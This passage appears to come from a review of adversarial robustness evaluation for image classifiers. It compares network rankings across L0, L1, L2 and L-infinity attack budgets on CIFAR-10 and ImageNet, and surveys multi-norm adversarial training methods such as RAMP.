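C6 is 31 percentage points more accurate than C8 under L-infinity attacks but 44 points less accurate under L1 attacks, so an evaluator who tested only one of these distances would choose a different network depending on which one it was. Weak attacks probably don't explain gaps this large, and a better attack could only lower C6's accuracy under L1.

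Some changes in rank reflect fairly small differences in score. C6 ranks low under L2, for example, but the networks ranked 6th to 16th there all score between 60.5 and 54.2. Networks trained for other distances explain only part of C6's fall, since even among the 12 networks with L-infinity training it ranks only sixth under L0, eighth under L1 and tenth under L2.

C10 and C11 allow a closer comparison of training distances because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same earlier work. C11, trained with L2, ranks 14 places above C10 under L0 and L1, and 12 places above it under L2. Under L-infinity, C10, which was trained with that distance, ranks three places above C11. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that L2 training protects more broadly.

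The training distance doesn't fully determine the rankings. C11 was trained only for L2, yet at the standard budgets it is more accurate than C9 in all three distances C9 was trained for. C12, which was trained for L-infinity, never ranks below eighth. The networks differ in design, training data and method, so the study can't isolate how much of any gap comes from the training distance.

### Several strong all-round networks on ImageNet

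On ImageNet, a network can rank high under several distances. I4 ranks first under L0, L1 and L2 and third under L-infinity, and I9 and I10 rank in the top four under all four distances. All three networks come from one study of architectures and training methods and were adversarially trained under L-infinity.

This consistency is easier to achieve because the pool contains no ImageNet networks specialised for L0, L1 or L2. Even so, L-infinity accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under the other distances. At the standard ImageNet budgets, I1 and I2 had almost equal accuracy under L-infinity (45.3% and 46.1%), but 8.1% and 36.1% under L1.

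### Changing the budget within one distance

Under L2, C19 has 70.3% accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for C9. Their curves cross beyond that budget, and C9 has a slightly higher index over the whole curve, at 60.4 against 59.5. C8 rises further, from 14th of the 20 networks at a budget of 0.5 to third by the index, because its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows.

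Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack at ten budgets. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places under L2. On ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places under L-infinity. These counts don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. At tiny budgets, the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. At very large budgets, most networks have accuracy close to zero, so a small difference can move a network several places.

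The L-infinity ranking on CIFAR-10 is much more stable. Apart from ties at 0%, no network moves by more than two places between the ranking by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and the ranking by the index. C6 is one of the networks that move. At 8/255, C4 has 67.9% accuracy under the new ensemble and C6 has 66.7%, a difference of 12 images in 1,000, but C6 has the higher index. Their curves must therefore cross, although Scionis and colleagues mention only one L-infinity pair that crosses beyond the standard budget, I1 and I3.

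### What fixed-budget leaderboards do well

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget, with separate leaderboards for L2 and L-infinity. This gives every defence the same clearly defined test. If an application has an L-infinity limit of 8/255, accuracy at that limit matters more than the area under the curve. For the CIFAR-10 networks in this study, the L-infinity test at 8/255 gave nearly the same order as the whole curve.

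AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard L-infinity budget. On the 13 held-out networks, which were not used to choose the ensembles, robust accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under the 12,000-query ensemble. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 13 of the 30 networks. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on each held-out network. Scionis and colleagues point out that the comparison favours AutoAttack, because they chose their ensembles to do well over the whole curve.

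At the standard budgets, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 of the 30 networks under L2 and on 20 under L1. The average improvement on the 13 held-out networks was 1.5 points under L2 and 0.6 under L1. The leaderboards' bigger weakness is their coverage. RobustBench has no L0 or L1 ranking, so a user can't see that C6 fails under L1 while C8 does well.

Another advantage of AutoAttack is its fourth attack, Square, which uses the network's outputs without computing gradients. The new ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that these ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without usable gradients. For example, the L2 weakness of Madry and colleagues' MNIST network became clear only under an attack that didn't use gradients.

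The index also depends on which networks are in the pool, so a score of 80% is meaningful only within that pool. Increasing the search budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries didn't change the ranking in six of the eight combinations of dataset and distance, and changed it only slightly in the other two. The study includes no one-step attacks, so it doesn't show how a ranking based on the fast gradient sign method would compare.

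### Training for several distances at once

Most work on training for several distances now aims for high union accuracy. C6's union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity can't exceed 7.8%, however well it does under L-infinity. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) proposed a method that later studies use as a baseline. The method first identifies the two distances whose budgets allow the most perturbations, usually L1 and L-infinity, and attacks each image under both. If the network already labels an image correctly under one of these attacks, the method penalises differences between its predictions under the two. It also trains on the more damaging of the two adversarial examples and adds useful parts of the weight changes from ordinary training.

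The table compares RAMP with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the same small network design and AutoAttack at the standard budgets. The "average" column is the mean of the three accuracies before it.

| Training examples | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three distances at random | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| All three distances | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
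| L1 or L-infinity at random | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| Worst of the three distances | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 44.6% |

Random choice between L1 and L-infinity has the best average, while RAMP has the best union accuracy and the lowest average before rounding. The best method can therefore depend on how an evaluator combines the distances. RAMP's lead over worst-case training is 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between training runs.

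The choice of budgets also matters. Training on a random choice of L1 or L-infinity attacks normally protects against L2 attacks too, because the L1 and L-infinity budgets cover most of the L2 perturbations. This no longer held when Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget from 0.5 to 1.5. Random choice then had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for worst-case training and 37.1% for RAMP. The gap between random choice and worst-case training had grown from 1.6 points to 10.1.

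Larger networks reach higher union accuracy. Jiang and Singh obtained 53.3% on CIFAR-10 by further training a large network already trained against L-infinity attacks with extra data. On ImageNet, their best result was 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for random choice between L1 and L-infinity on the same network, but clean accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.0%.

Protection against these three distances didn't extend reliably to L0. In a separate test of larger CIFAR-10 networks, RAMP had 55.5% accuracy against an L0 attack that it hadn't trained on. This was the same as L-infinity training alone and lower than L1 training alone, which had 79.0%. C8 also had L1 training, so its high L0 rank in Scionis and colleagues' study fits this result.

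*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy to date for two sets of budgets, one with the L-infinity budget reduced to 2/255 and the other with the L2 budget increased to 1.5.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, sought to reduce the computation needed to train on many attacks. They used 21, including L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks and changes such as blur, fog and distortion. Their method uses one attack per training step. It more often selects attacks that have recently improved overall robustness, but uses the others often enough to keep its estimates up to date. Training took about 2,400 seconds on average, compared with about 47,000 for methods that compute every attack at each step.

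On CIFAR-10, this raised the network's average accuracy under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks from 31.1% to 52.9%. Cycling through the attacks in a fixed order gave a slightly higher average, 54.0%, but did worse against the other changes. Wang and colleagues report averages rather than union accuracy, so it is unclear whether the network remained weak under one of the distances. They also found that adding more types of attack to the training steadily but slightly reduced accuracy under the three distances.
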